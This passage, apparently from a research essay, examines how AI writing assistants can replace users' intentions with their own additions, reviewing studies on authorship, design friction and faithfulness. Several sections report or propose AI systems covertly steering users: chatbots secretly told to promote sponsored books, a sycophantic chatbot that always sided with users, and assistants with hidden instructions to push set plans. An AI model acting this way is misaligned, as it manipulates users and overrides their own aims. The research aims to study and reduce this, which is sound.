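claiming = commitments claimed as their own ÷ commitments restated = 3 ÷ 4 = 75%.

This would fill the gap in Zindulka and colleagues' source memory test, which didn't ask about the details AI had added.

Some of the seven are common proposals that the user might have thought of alone, so we need a comparison with people who elaborated the same vague idea without AI. If those people mention one of the seven on average, then about three of the user's four restatements are due to the plan. The user may also be right to claim a commitment, since they may have blamed high rents for years without saying so in the message, but only an earlier record can show whether they did.

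The count also depends on how finely the auditors divide the plan. "A tax after a year" could be one commitment or two, so they need a rule before they see the user's later answers. Counting every commitment equally hides differences in importance, since this user cares far more about the car-free street than about the date the tax begins. A user may leave out a commitment they forgot but would still defend if asked. The researcher should therefore follow the free description with direct questions about all seven commitments, and include a few proposals that were never in the plan to see how readily the user agrees with anything.

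### Give the user and the assistant different information

Researchers faced an extreme version of the question "Whose idea is it?" in the 1990s. In facilitated communication, a helper called a facilitator supports the hand or arm of a disabled person who speaks little or not at all while that person types. Many autistic people appeared to write fluent sentences this way, and their families and carers believed the sentences expressed the person's own thoughts. Asking the person whether the words were theirs couldn't settle this, because the reply came through the same facilitator.

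Wheeler, Jacobson and colleagues (1993) solved this problem by controlling what the resident and the facilitator each knew. They tested nine facilitators with 12 residents of an autism programme in New York State who were its most accomplished users of the method. The residents looked at pictures of familiar objects and typed their names. In some trials only the resident saw a picture, and in others the facilitator also saw one, either the same or different. When the pictures differed, the only correct labels the residents typed were for the facilitator's picture.

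The facilitators weren't cheating. *Do Critics of FC “Presume Lack of Competence”?*, an account on a website critical of the method, reports that they firmly believed in it and that the researchers had expected to find at least some evidence that it worked. All 12 residents had agreed through facilitated typing to take part, although the researchers also obtained permission from parents, guardians or a committee.

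Other tests had the same result. Eberlin, McConnachie and colleagues (1993) kept facilitators from seeing or hearing the questions put to 21 people with autism. None of the 21 showed unexpected literacy, even after 20 hours of training. In a test of 11 pairs in *Controlled Studies*, the typed answers were correct when the facilitator knew them. When the facilitator didn't know the answer or couldn't see the keyboard, only three answers were even partly correct. A systematic review, *Facilitated communication and authorship* (2014), concluded that facilitators author the messages. A later review by Hemsley, Bryant and colleagues, *Systematic review of facilitated communication 2014–2018 finds no new evidence*, found nothing to change that conclusion.

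The debate continues over newer methods, in which the facilitator holds a letter board instead of the person's hand. The Transmitter's *Still no proof for facilitated spelling methods* reports on a review that found 5,856 studies mentioning these methods, none of which adequately tested who wrote the messages. The psychologist Vikram Jaswal objects that the review excluded relevant evidence, such as eye-tracking, and other advocates argue that the tests make people anxious and therefore likely to fail. Anxiety could explain wrong or missing answers, but not why the typists in Wheeler and colleagues' experiment named objects that only the facilitator had seen.

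A researcher could adapt the test to AI assistants. Before the conversation, the user reads a briefing which says that the council owns most of the empty shops. Hidden instructions tell the assistant that private landlords own them. Each side also receives several other facts that the other lacks. After the conversation, the researcher counts how many of these facts appear in the finished plan:

user's share = facts only the user had ÷ (facts only the user had + facts only the assistant had).

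If the plan contains two facts from the user and six from the assistant, the user's share is 2 ÷ 8 = 25%. Repeating the count on what the user writes unaided a week later shows whose information they now rely on.

A low share is hard to interpret because an assistant, unlike a facilitator, is supposed to supply facts, and it can't use anything the user never typed. Cases where the user's information conflicts with the assistant's are more revealing than totals. For example, a user who has read that the council owns the shops but still signs a plan to tax private landlords has let the assistant's information override their own. But the user read about the council's ownership only minutes earlier, and people probably defend an old conviction about parking more firmly than a fact from a briefing. The test covers only facts, so it can't show whose values determined who should pay. The researcher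 also has to correct any false briefing afterwards.

### Measuring the human share of a text

Some researchers measure the user's contribution directly from the probabilities that a language model assigns to text. In information theory, an improbable text carries more information than a predictable one. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, use this to calculate how much of a text's information came from the user's prompt. If *x* is the prompt, *y* is the finished text and *p* is the probability the model assigns, then

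information in the text: *I*(*y*) = −log *p*(*y*)

information left once the prompt is known: *I*(*y*|*x*) = −log *p*(*y*|*x*)

human share = (*I*(*y*) − *I*(*y*|*x*)) ÷ *I*(*y*).

Suppose a plan contains 1,000 bits of information when the model is given no prompt, and 850 bits when it is given the user's message. The message accounts for 150 bits, so the human share is 15%. In two real conversations that Xie and colleagues analysed, the share was 92.86% for a request to edit or rewrite a text and 16.14% for a request for creative writing. Human judges agreed with the measure in 95.93% of 1,500 comparisons about which of two texts had more human input. But the researchers had left out pairs whose scores were within 0.1 of each other, which would have been the hardest to judge.

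Xie and colleagues warn that their measure doesn't capture creativity or authorship. It doesn't capture intention either. If an assistant offers a tax and grants as equally likely options and the user picks one, the choice adds only one bit of information, though it settles who pays. A user who pastes in a long newspaper article and asks for light editing would get a high human share, even if they disagreed with the article. A reversal like the one in Claude Haiku's grammar edit would hardly affect the score of a whole essay. A low human share suggests that a text may contain many added commitments, but someone still has to read the text to find them.

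### Telling learning from displacement

A user who heard a good argument for the tax and one who lost sight of their earlier view can show the same pull. To tell them apart, a researcher can keep the recommendation fixed and vary the reasons for it. One group gets a plan that supports the tax with evidence about rents and vacancies in similar towns. Another group gets a plan of the same length and tone whose only argument is that a tax would be bold and forward-looking. If the pull is 0.30 in both groups, the evidence made little difference. If it is 0.30 with the evidence and 0.10 without, most of the movement was a response to reasons. This test complements the Cornell comparison with a static list, which kept the arguments similar and changed how people encountered them.

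The researcher can also take away a reason by telling users, a week later, that rents in their town are lower than the plan claimed. Those who supported the tax because of high rents should then support it less. Those whose support doesn't change may have found other reasons, so the researcher has to ask for them. Forgetting a reason doesn't prove displacement, though, because people sensibly hold many views whose original evidence they have forgotten.

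Showing users their first answer gives further evidence. Someone who has learned something can usually recognise the old view and explain what changed, for example that they wanted parking until they read that most shoppers arrive by bus. Someone whose view was displaced may be surprised that they ever asked for parking, and may want to return to their first answer. But Trouche and colleagues' results suggest that a label saying "your earlier answer" would attract people whatever the answer was. The researcher can test for this by showing all users their old and new answers, but labelling them for only half the users. If many more people return to the old answer when it has a label, the label is partly causing them to prefer it.

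### A combined study

These methods offset some of each other's weaknesses, so a single study could use most of them. Its participants would be adults who live in towns with empty shops and have some reason to care about the outcome. A few weeks beforehand, everyone would complete a survey on local issues. A random subset would also answer questions about vacancy taxes, grants, parking and car-free streets, and say how settled each of their views is.

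Everyone later types a sentence or two about the shops. The researchers then randomly assign them to one of four groups:

- an assistant with hidden instructions to propose a tax and a car-free street;
- an assistant with hidden instructions to propose grants and more parking, and to rule out a tax;
- an ordinary assistant with no instructions about what to propose;
- no assistant, with the same amount of time to write a plan alone.

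All the assistants have the same name and description. The ordinary one shows what happens when nobody has deliberately biased it. Participants edit the plan and say whether it expresses what they want, and their answers give the endorsement rates for the rival plans. They report their views immediately, after a week and after a month. The commitment audit takes place at one week. At the end, those who completed the full first survey see their original answers, half of them with labels.

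The Cornell assistants shifted opinion by about 0.20 standard deviations, the difference Clifford and colleagues used in their sample-size figures. By those figures, comparing two groups takes about 1,000 people without a first record and up to 600 with one. Each group therefore needs 500 participants without a first record and 300 with one, for a total of 3,200 people who stay to the end. The researchers would need to recruit more than that and check who drops out, because if people who dislike the tax plan are the least likely to return, the pull will look stronger than it was.

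The conflicting briefings and the plans with weaker reasons would need separate experiments, because they change what participants know. For participants whose first views were recorded, the main study could distinguish these patterns:

| Before the plan | A month after a plan for a car-free street | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| No view on cars | Favours a car-free street | The plan filled in an open question |
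| Wanted parking | Endorsed the plan at first, but wants parking again | Endorsement without lasting change |
| Wanted parking | Favours a car-free street and can explain what changed | The user probably learned something |
| Wanted parking | Favours a car-free street and believes they always did | Replacement that the user didn't notice |

Some people in every row would have changed their minds without a plan, so the researchers would compare how often each pattern occurs in the four groups. If the last pattern is no more common among people with an assistant than among those who wrote alone, the assistant probably isn't the cause. Participants who didn't first record what they wanted can't appear in the table, since nobody knows their starting view. But if the plans move them much further than the other participants, recording a view helped people keep it, and the effect measured in the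 groups that did so is smaller than the effect on ordinary users, who aren't asked first.

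## Ways to keep the user's intention in place

If recording a view helps people keep it, users could protect their idea by writing a few sentences about it before they ask for a plan. The user with the empty shops would probably have mentioned parking. This would also help the assistant, since a full paragraph from the writer roughly halved the distortion in the British experiment. Other remedies act inside the model, while the assistant is writing, or after the user has read the plan, and nearly all of them take time or effort.

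### Before the plan: writing first

Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, built this step into a chatbot as part of a study of design friction, meaning obstacles that designers add to software to make people stop and think. The 24 participants each wrote eight paragraphs of 50 to 80 words on subjects such as nuclear power and universal basic income. They wrote one with an ordinary chatbot, one without AI, and one with each of six chatbots that added friction.

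With User Echo, participants had to draft a tentative answer to their own request before the chatbot replied with feedback and further ideas. Elenchus, named after Socrates' method of cross-examination, only asked questions. Think Multiplier required at least 20 words per request and replied with about half as many words as it received. Less is More replied one sentence at a time. Hold Reveal blurred its reply unless the user held down four keys at once, and Timer Lockout hid the reply again after 15 seconds.

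After each paragraph, participants rated their workload and sense of ownership. At the end of the session, after an interview and 50 simple sums, they wrote down as much of their paragraphs as they could remember. The table shows the averages for the ordinary chatbot and how far each alternative's averages differed from them.

| Version | Felt ownership (1–5) | Recall (0–1) | Workload | Minutes taken |
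|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 2.00 | 0.38 | baseline | 3.15 |
| User Echo | +1.04 | +0.07 (not significant) | +2.13 | +2.0 to 2.3 |
| Elenchus | +2.25 | +0.40 | +5.59 | +2.96 |
| Think Multiplier | +1.92 | +0.23 | +5.73 | +3.41 |
| Less is More | +1.38 | +0.21 | +4.56 | +2.0 to 2.3 |
| Timer Lockout | +1.21 | +0.29 | +5.65 | +2.0 to 2.3 |
| Hold Reveal | +1.00 | +0.23 | +4.55 | +2.0 to 2.3 |
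| No AI | +2.71 | +0.50 | +3.44 | +1.33 |

The last row weakens the case for adding friction. When participants wrote alone, they felt more ownership, remembered more and finished sooner than with any of the six chatbots, and only User Echo took less work than writing alone. Elenchus comes closest to writing alone on ownership and recall because it made participants do the writing, but they needed about a minute and a half longer than when they wrote alone. Its questions would have to improve the content to justify the extra time, and Chen and Gero didn't measure quality.

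User Echo was the easiest of the six versions to use but the only one that didn't significantly improve recall. Once participants had stated a position, they could still let the chatbot write the paragraph. One participant typed what they knew about space exploration and then asked for a short summary in "my words and some additional insight provided by you". Yet when Chen and Gero asked participants which version gave them the greatest sense of ownership, User Echo was the second most common answer. People liked that it asked for their idea first, even when the model supplied much of the final detail.

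Neither ownership nor recall shows whether a paragraph matched what its writer thought. For checking this, User Echo's main benefit may be the tentative answer, because the user can compare it with the finished text. Chen and Gero didn't test whether anyone did.

An older study suggests that doing a task unaided first may not protect people from an AI's mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, had expected it to. They asked 197 people to judge which of two colours of cell was more common in pictures of tissue. A simulated AI was always wrong about one kind of picture. Participants who began without it misjudged only 7% of those pictures, but their error rate rose to 37% once the advice appeared, the same as for people who had the advice from the start. About four in five participants noticed that the AI made mistakes.

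Practice at the task therefore gave no protection. But these participants never recorded their own answer for a picture before seeing the AI's. A user who writes "I want more parking near the shops" has recorded an answer to a question that the plan will also cover. That is closer to what the Lund participants had done when they caught a false answer. Thinking about town centres in general is probably not enough. Chen and Gero also cite more encouraging work by Zhi and colleagues, in which starting a task alone before using a language model could support better critical thinking if people had enough time.

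### Before the plan: asking what matters

Most people won't write a paragraph before asking for help, so the assistant may have to ask what they want. Choosing the right question is hard. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* gives the example of a request for a picture of a family at breakfast. The assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the question about the table matters more.

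The value of a question is the expected quality of the best reply after hearing the answer, minus the expected quality of the best reply without asking. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that the user wants a tax on owners of empty shops and a 40% chance that they want grants for those owners. A plan that suits the user scores 10 points, and one that doesn't scores 2. If the assistant assumes the user wants the tax, the expected score is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 points. If it asks first, the score is 10, so the question is worth 3.2 points, minus the effort of answering it. Asking whether the tax should start after twelve months or fifteen is worth nothing if the user would be happy with either.

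The researchers trained a small model on this principle. They removed some details from detailed descriptions of images and rewarded the model for the share of missing details it recovered by questioning a simulated user. In a preregistered test with 76 people and 456 sessions, the assistant helped participants match a reference image significantly better than it did before training, with fewer questions and in less time. Clarifying questions therefore don't have to slow people down, at least when the assistant has learned which ones to ask.

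These participants had a reference image to match, so their goal was complete before the first question, just as the user already knew they wanted parking. But the user had no view on who should pay, so Jo and colleagues' objection to such training still applies there. The user might invent a preference to be helpful, and the calculation above would count it as a recovered intention.

Assistants that search the web may need more encouragement to ask clarifying questions. Su and Cardie found that models became even less likely to ask one when they had retrieved documents. The documents make a question easier to answer, but they can't show which question the user meant.

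### While the assistant is writing

A single plan can make the vacancy tax look like the obvious conclusion, while a second plan that differs on who pays shows the user that there is a decision to make. The case for offering contrasting versions is mostly this argument, because there is still no good evidence that they protect the user's intention. Chen and Gero's survey of 73 friction designs includes interfaces that show several AI outputs side by side, but comparing tax plans this way helps only if they differ on something the user cares about, rather than just in tone.

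Offering two options also influences the user's choice. A tax and grants leave out a library, flats, and waiting to see what happens. Ram and colleagues' point about candidate sets applies here, since a different pair might have produced a different preference. The assistant can reduce this problem, but not remove it, by saying that the user may reject both. Two options also give the user twice as much to read.

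The assistant could also mark the commitments it has added. The closest large test of such marks comes from shopping. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose an e-book with either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers secretly picked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. When they told the chatbot to promote those books, 61.2% of participants chose one, compared with 22.4% of those who used the search engine. Another group knew that the chatbot would promote some books and saw a "Sponsored" label on each one. In that group, 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, which wasn't a statistically significant drop from 61.2%.

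This is discouraging, though the two kinds of mark serve different purposes. A "Sponsored" label gives readers information about the seller's motive, but a sponsored novel may still be good. A note reading "you didn't mention this" identifies a sentence for the user to compare with their own wishes. The note may work better for that reason, but nobody should assume so. It would surely work worse if the assistant marked thirty trivial additions along with the car-free street.

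### What authorship tools measure

Several writing tools from 2025 and 2026 keep the AI's contributions small or visible, which their designers describe as preserving authorship. The designers' studies mostly measure how much users feel the writing is their own.

Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026), in *Who Owns the Text?*, built an editor that suggested at most one sentence at a time, and only when the writer asked. The suggestion appeared in grey and turned black if the writer accepted it. The 176 participants wrote an email without AI, and a proposal and a cover letter with it. They felt less ownership of the two AI-assisted texts, by 1.03 and 0.85 points on a seven-point scale. Roughly 30% of the words in those texts came from accepted suggestions. Every suggestion was short and grey, so the study can't show whether either feature helped. The drop in ownership may also be partly due to the different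 kinds of document.

The researchers did vary whether the AI imitated the writer's style, using a sample of their earlier writing. Imitation raised felt ownership by 0.43 points, even though it also raised the AI's share of the text by about five percentage points. A developer could therefore increase felt ownership by making the AI's additions harder to recognise, but someone who wants to keep their own intention needs those additions to be easier to recognise.

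*PEERPEN* (Kim, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for people who answer posts on mental health forums. It shows each proposed deletion in red and each proposed addition in green, and the writer accepts or rejects them one by one. In interviews, the 15 participants attributed their sense of ownership to supplying the message's intended meaning and making the final decision on its wording. *AnchoredAI* (Lou, Crowley and colleagues) tested attaching an AI's comments to the passages they concerned instead of listing them in a chat window. Writers made more targeted revisions and felt more in control, but it took more mental effort.

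Seeing each change should make it easier to catch a reversed comparison or a missing "perhaps". But a person can accept twenty sensible changes and end up with a text that argues for something they didn't intend. *From Intention to Text* (Fan, Davis and Viberg, 2026) describes WriteFlow, an assistant designed to address this drift. It helps writers set goals in conversation and later checks the draft against them. If the draft no longer matches a goal, the writer can change either one. Both options are useful because people are entitled to change their minds while writing, as long as they notice. The evidence is thin, though. Twelve people tried a prototype that a human operator controlled behind the scenes, and the researchers analysed what the participants did and said, not how closely their texts matched their intentions.

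### Warnings, instructions and reward models

After their main experiment, Röttger and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the distortion. The first tested whether writers accepted distorted paragraphs because they didn't realise that AI distorts. A new group of 669 writers followed the same procedure, but some had to acknowledge a pop-up notice before editing the AI paragraph and again before choosing between the two versions. One notice named changes that earlier writers had disliked, such as seeming more extreme. Another named changes they had welcomed, such as seeming clearer, and a third named both.

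Writers who saw no notice edited 23.1% of the AI paragraphs and preferred 57.8% of them to their own, and no notice changed either rate significantly. Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance probably doesn't explain the preference for AI text. That conclusion may be too strong, because the notices didn't point to any specific sentence, and a writer can know that AI tends to exaggerate without seeing that it has exaggerated in a particular paragraph.

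Warnings have also failed where the influence is more personal. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner saying that the chatbot might agree with them "even when you are wrong" made people trust it less, but they were still about as sure that they were right and no more willing to make amends. The study can't exclude a small benefit, but its results and the failed warnings in the autocomplete experiments suggest that a general notice is a poor defence. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest changing the chatbot's behaviour instead, for instance by having it ask questions before it takes sides.

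Röttger and colleagues then tried to change the AI text itself. They recruited 769 more writers, gave the model only their bullet points, and focused on its tendency to make writers' positions seem more extreme. The simplest method was to add 113 words to the model's instructions, explaining the problem and asking it to preserve the writer's stance. The distortion was 7.4 points without the added words and 6.2 with them, a difference that isn't statistically significant.

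The method that worked was to generate several paragraphs and pick the most faithful. The researchers used the ratings from their first experiment to train two reward models. One predicted where readers would place an AI paragraph on a scale from 0 (against) to 100 (in favour). The other predicted, from the bullet points, where readers would have placed the writer's own paragraph. For each candidate, the software calculated

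δ = |AI paragraph − 50| − |writer's own paragraph − 50|.

A positive δ means the candidate would make the writer seem more extreme, and a negative δ means it would make them seem more moderate. The software multiplied the size of δ by 0.688 if it was positive and by 0.448 if it was negative, because 68.8% of the earlier writers had objected to seeming more extreme and 44.8% had objected to seeming more moderate. It then used the candidate with the lowest result.

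Suppose the writer's own paragraph would come out at 70, and the candidates at 85, 74 and 64. Their δ values are 15, 4 and −6, so their scores are 10.3, 2.75 and 2.69. The mildest candidate narrowly wins with the lowest score, although the second is closer to the writer's position.

This cut the distortion from 7.4 points to 3.4, a reduction of 54.6% by the researchers' unrounded figures. It is the strongest result in this area, but the formula compares only distances from the middle of the scale, so a paragraph at 30 would score zero distortion for a writer at 70, despite arguing for the other side. A model given the writer's reasons will rarely produce such a paragraph. The method also controls only how strongly a text seems to argue, so it wouldn't detect a new reason or an added tax.

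### Why writers liked the faithful version less

Writers preferred the AI paragraph to their own in 58.9% of cases without the selection step and in 48.8% with it. The likely reason is that readers who find a writer extreme also tend to find them confident (a correlation of 0.60) and clear (0.52). When the software chose less extreme paragraphs, it also lost about 27% of the gains in apparent confidence and clarity, and 17% of the gain in apparent knowledge. For example, "Owners who leave shops empty should pay" is easier to follow than the same sentence with two conditions attached, but it also sounds more extreme.

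Writers preferred the selected paragraphs less often, but those paragraphs may have served them no worse. The writers never learned how readers saw their own paragraphs, so they couldn't know which AI version came closer. They still preferred the AI text in nearly half of cases. But training a model on people's choices will tend to move it away from the faithful version, and a developer who releases the faithful version will lose some approval.

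By contrast, OpenAI's October 2026 post *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a revised Model Spec in which faithfulness to human intent comes first among five values. It says models should serve what people value, within limits that OpenAI sets, and should normally treat a person's instructions as the best evidence of what that person values. The selected paragraphs are an improvement by this standard, since most writers said they didn't want to seem more extreme.

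The standard is harder to apply to the empty shops. If the assistant can find out that the user wants parking, faithfulness to the user's intent rules out closing the street. But the user has no intent yet about who should pay. An assistant could be faithful by leaving that question open and saying so, but a user who asked for a plan may find that unhelpful, and raters may too. A published aim also doesn't establish how a model behaves. Chen and Gero mention one product that accepts some friction, ChatGPT's Study Mode, which OpenAI introduced in July 2025. It takes users through problems step by step, but they have to turn it on.

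### After the plan

A record of who contributed what can correct a mistaken memory. Most people can't rely on recall, because participants who had written up an AI's idea often later claimed it as their own. Chat logs already contain this information, but few people will search one six months later. Zhang and colleagues propose that editors keep a faint mark on text that came from AI, along with a history that separates human edits from accepted suggestions. They haven't built or tested either. In their own editor, the grey marking on AI text disappeared as soon as the writer accepted a sentence.

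Such records could also help people who wrote everything themselves. Participants in the PeerPen study expected that once AI help became common on a forum, readers would doubt even replies written without AI.

A record can't undo a change of view. Olson and colleagues' students moved towards answers even when they knew the answers weren't theirs. Telling people afterwards how they were influenced also seems to achieve little. Salvi and colleagues let participants keep their chosen book or take a dollar, and between 30% and 39% kept the book. The researchers then revealed which books the chatbot had been promoting and offered the same choice. In the groups where the chatbot had actively persuaded people, the share who kept the book fell by only about five percentage points.

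Some of those readers presumably liked the book. They also couldn't exchange it, so anyone who regretted the choice could gain only a dollar. A debriefing about the empty shops should give the user a fuller chance to reconsider the decision. Asking whether they would still choose the tax over grants is more useful than telling them that the assistant proposed it.

Users can also check the idea without software by restating it from memory. A day later, the user closes the plan, writes three sentences about what they want for the town, and compares them with the note they made at the start. If the parking in the note is missing from the new sentences, they can ask themselves why. This check is untested and carries a risk. In Strandberg and colleagues' experiments, people who accepted a false answer and then explained it held on to it more firmly, so a user who rehearses the plan's arguments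 may only become more convinced by them. Comparing the sentences with the first note is therefore essential. A user without a first note is probably better off listing what they would miss if the council carried out the plan.

### The empty shops, with more care

Suppose the user again types "our town should do something about the empty shops". This time the assistant asks which closed shops they miss and what keeps them from going into town more often. The user replies that they miss the hardware shop, and that they usually drive to the retail park now that the car park behind the bank has closed. The assistant hadn't mentioned parking, so that idea can't have come from its questions.

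The assistant then says that any plan has to settle who pays, and describes two possibilities. A tax on vacant premises would raise money but would also hit owners who can't find a tenant. Grants for owners who let to new businesses might fill the shops sooner but would give public money to landlords. The assistant adds that the user can reject both or leave the matter open. The user answers that the choice depends on whether the owners are really trying to let, which the user doesn't know. The assistant writes a short plan and marks where each part came from.

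| Part of the plan | Mark |
|---|---|
| Attract useful shops, such as a hardware shop | You said this |
| Provide parking close to the main street | Based on what you said about the car park |
| Find out who owns the empty shops and what rent they ask | Based on your answer about the owners |
| Choose between a tax and grants after that | You left this open |
| Let new businesses try a shop for three months at a low rent | Added by the assistant |

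The first plan contained four unmarked additions, one of which contradicted the user. This plan has only one addition, which is marked, and it gives the user something to find out before they write to the council. But it is less impressive to read, and some users would have preferred the first.

The marks can be wrong, since a model that can reverse a student's comparison while correcting grammar can also attribute to a user a view they never expressed. A false attribution would be worse than no mark, because people in Trouche and colleagues' experiments gave extra weight to an arbitrary number when it was labeled "your answer". So the user should check the rows marked as theirs at least as carefully as the row marked as added.

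### When it isn't worth the trouble

A question is worth asking when the answer could change the result and the user would find a wrong guess hard to spot or undo. Neither condition holds for the email to the dentist or for a request for ten quiz team names, where the user will recognise a good one on sight.

Some users have already made the decisions that friction is meant to leave to them. One of Chen and Gero's participants knew what they wanted to argue and was looking for "information or things to back up my thoughts", so the questions from Elenchus only got in the way. Others delegate on purpose, or want a draft to disagree with. If an assistant questions all of these users, they will learn to avoid its questions. With Think Multiplier, one participant reached the 20-word minimum by adding rows of single letters, and another pasted in the chatbot's earlier replies.

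In the same experiment, participants wrote their 50 to 80 words faster alone than with any of the six careful chatbots. Someone with a strong opinion and one important paragraph to write might therefore do best to write it alone and ask the assistant only to check for mistakes. Few people have time to write a ten-page proposal alone, but an assistant helping with one can decide most details without asking. It should ask the user with the empty shops about parking and who pays, but it can pick the month in which the tax begins.
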